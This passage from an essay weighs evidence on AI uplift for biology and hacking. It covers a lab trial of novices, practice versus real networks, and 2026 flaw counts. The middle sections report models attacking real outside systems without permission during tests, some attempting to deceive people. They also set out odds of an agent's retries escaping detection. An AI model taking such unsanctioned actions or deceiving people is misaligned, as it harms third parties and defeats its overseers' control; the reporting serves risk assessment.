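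Other results from the trial point to a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with no benefit, or with more than double the chance of success, but not with the very large effects some people feared.

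The kind of task probably explains much of why the two trials came out so differently. The age of the models can't explain it, because both trials used many of the same models. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, novices had to give an answer, so they could succeed by copying what the model wrote. In the laboratory trial, participants had to carry out the instructions, notice when cells looked unhealthy, and get three long tasks right.

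The models also made mistakes that the novices couldn't catch. They often suggested wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

The internet was also a better alternative to a model than it might seem. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows what good technique looks like. Similarly, novices apparently had little use for a model when they had the right document. Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from AI in only one set of tasks, for which they had given every participant the scientific paper that described the method. People without AI scored 58% on those tasks, and people with it scored 53%.

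Poor elicitation may also have held the laboratory group back. Four in ten never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. But people who used the models more didn't do noticeably better at growing cells, so more prompting of the same kind probably wouldn't have been enough.

Changes in opinion during the eight weeks suggest how impressions of danger arise. People with AI came to think it helped them less than they had thought in the second week, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Experts and superforecasters had also expected too much, predicting on average that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without.

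The trial is less reassuring about how hard the work is. Scientists had expected novices to struggle to grow cells, because people usually learn the skill from an experienced colleague, but more than half of those with only the internet managed it. Practical know-how may therefore be a weaker barrier than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, at least for some steps.

The laboratory work was also easier in some ways than it would be in real life. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, simplified parts of the work, and didn't require anyone to combine the separate tasks into one project. But participants could work only during the sessions, and someone with a year to spend might get much further.

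By December 2026 the models in both trials were well over a year old. The laboratory group got access to GPT-5 only on day 28, and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer systems designed for biology make fewer errors with genetic sequences. Their trial is good evidence that high scores on biology questions in mid-2025 overstated how much AI helped novices in a laboratory. It would take another trial to find out how far that is still true.

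### Practice networks and real ones

Hacking tests can overstate danger because a practice network is usually an easier target than a well-run company's network. AISI's networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the models weren't penalized for doing things that would set off security alerts. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

Retrying is riskier on a network that somebody is watching. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes 30 failed attempts while moving through a network, and each has a 5% chance of alerting the security team. The chance that nobody notices is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. On a practice network, the same 30 failures cost only a few dollars in tokens. An agent that succeeds there by trying everything might do much worse on a watched network, while a more careful agent with the same test score might not.

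In the summer of 2026, however, several models attacked real targets during tests. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking challenge, an agent had acted without permission against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Some involved attempts to deceive people.

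AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the classifiers that block hacking. The challenge was close to impossible, which may have pushed the agents towards unusual methods, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. AISI doesn't believe any real harm resulted, but it isn't certain when the agents understood that their targets were real.

In other tests, models broke into real companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* report similar break-ins by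 other developers' models.

These incidents seriously weaken the argument that success on a practice network means nothing outside it. Many real systems are poorly protected, and a practice network without defenders may resemble them fairly closely. But a list of successful break-ins can't show how often such attacks succeed, or how a model would do against an alert security team. The incidents also provide more evidence about propensity than most hacking evidence does, because nobody had asked the models to attack those targets.

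### More recorded flaws, the same share exploited

If AI had made hacking much easier, we would expect some sign of it in the number of flaws that attackers exploit. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but the share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

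This is evidence that not every flaw AI finds will soon become an attack. An attacker still needs a working exploit, a target that hasn't installed the fix, and a reason to attack it. Many people who use AI to look for flaws are defenders, who report them so that others can fix them. Anyone judging only by the number of new flaws would therefore overestimate the danger.

However, the number of flaws that attackers exploited seems to have at least doubled, even though their share of all recorded flaws barely changed. At 1.4%, 100,000 recorded flaws would include about 1,400 exploited ones. The same share of the 2025 total, which was below 50,000, would be fewer than 700.

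The figures don't show that AI caused that increase. Attackers may have used AI to write the exploits, or they may have had more published flaws to choose from. The 2026 count is also incomplete, because attackers can exploit a flaw months after somebody records it, and some exploit flaws that nobody else knows about. Each flaw counts once, whether attackers use it against one company or ten thousand, so the damage could have changed a little or a lot while the figure stayed at 1.4%.
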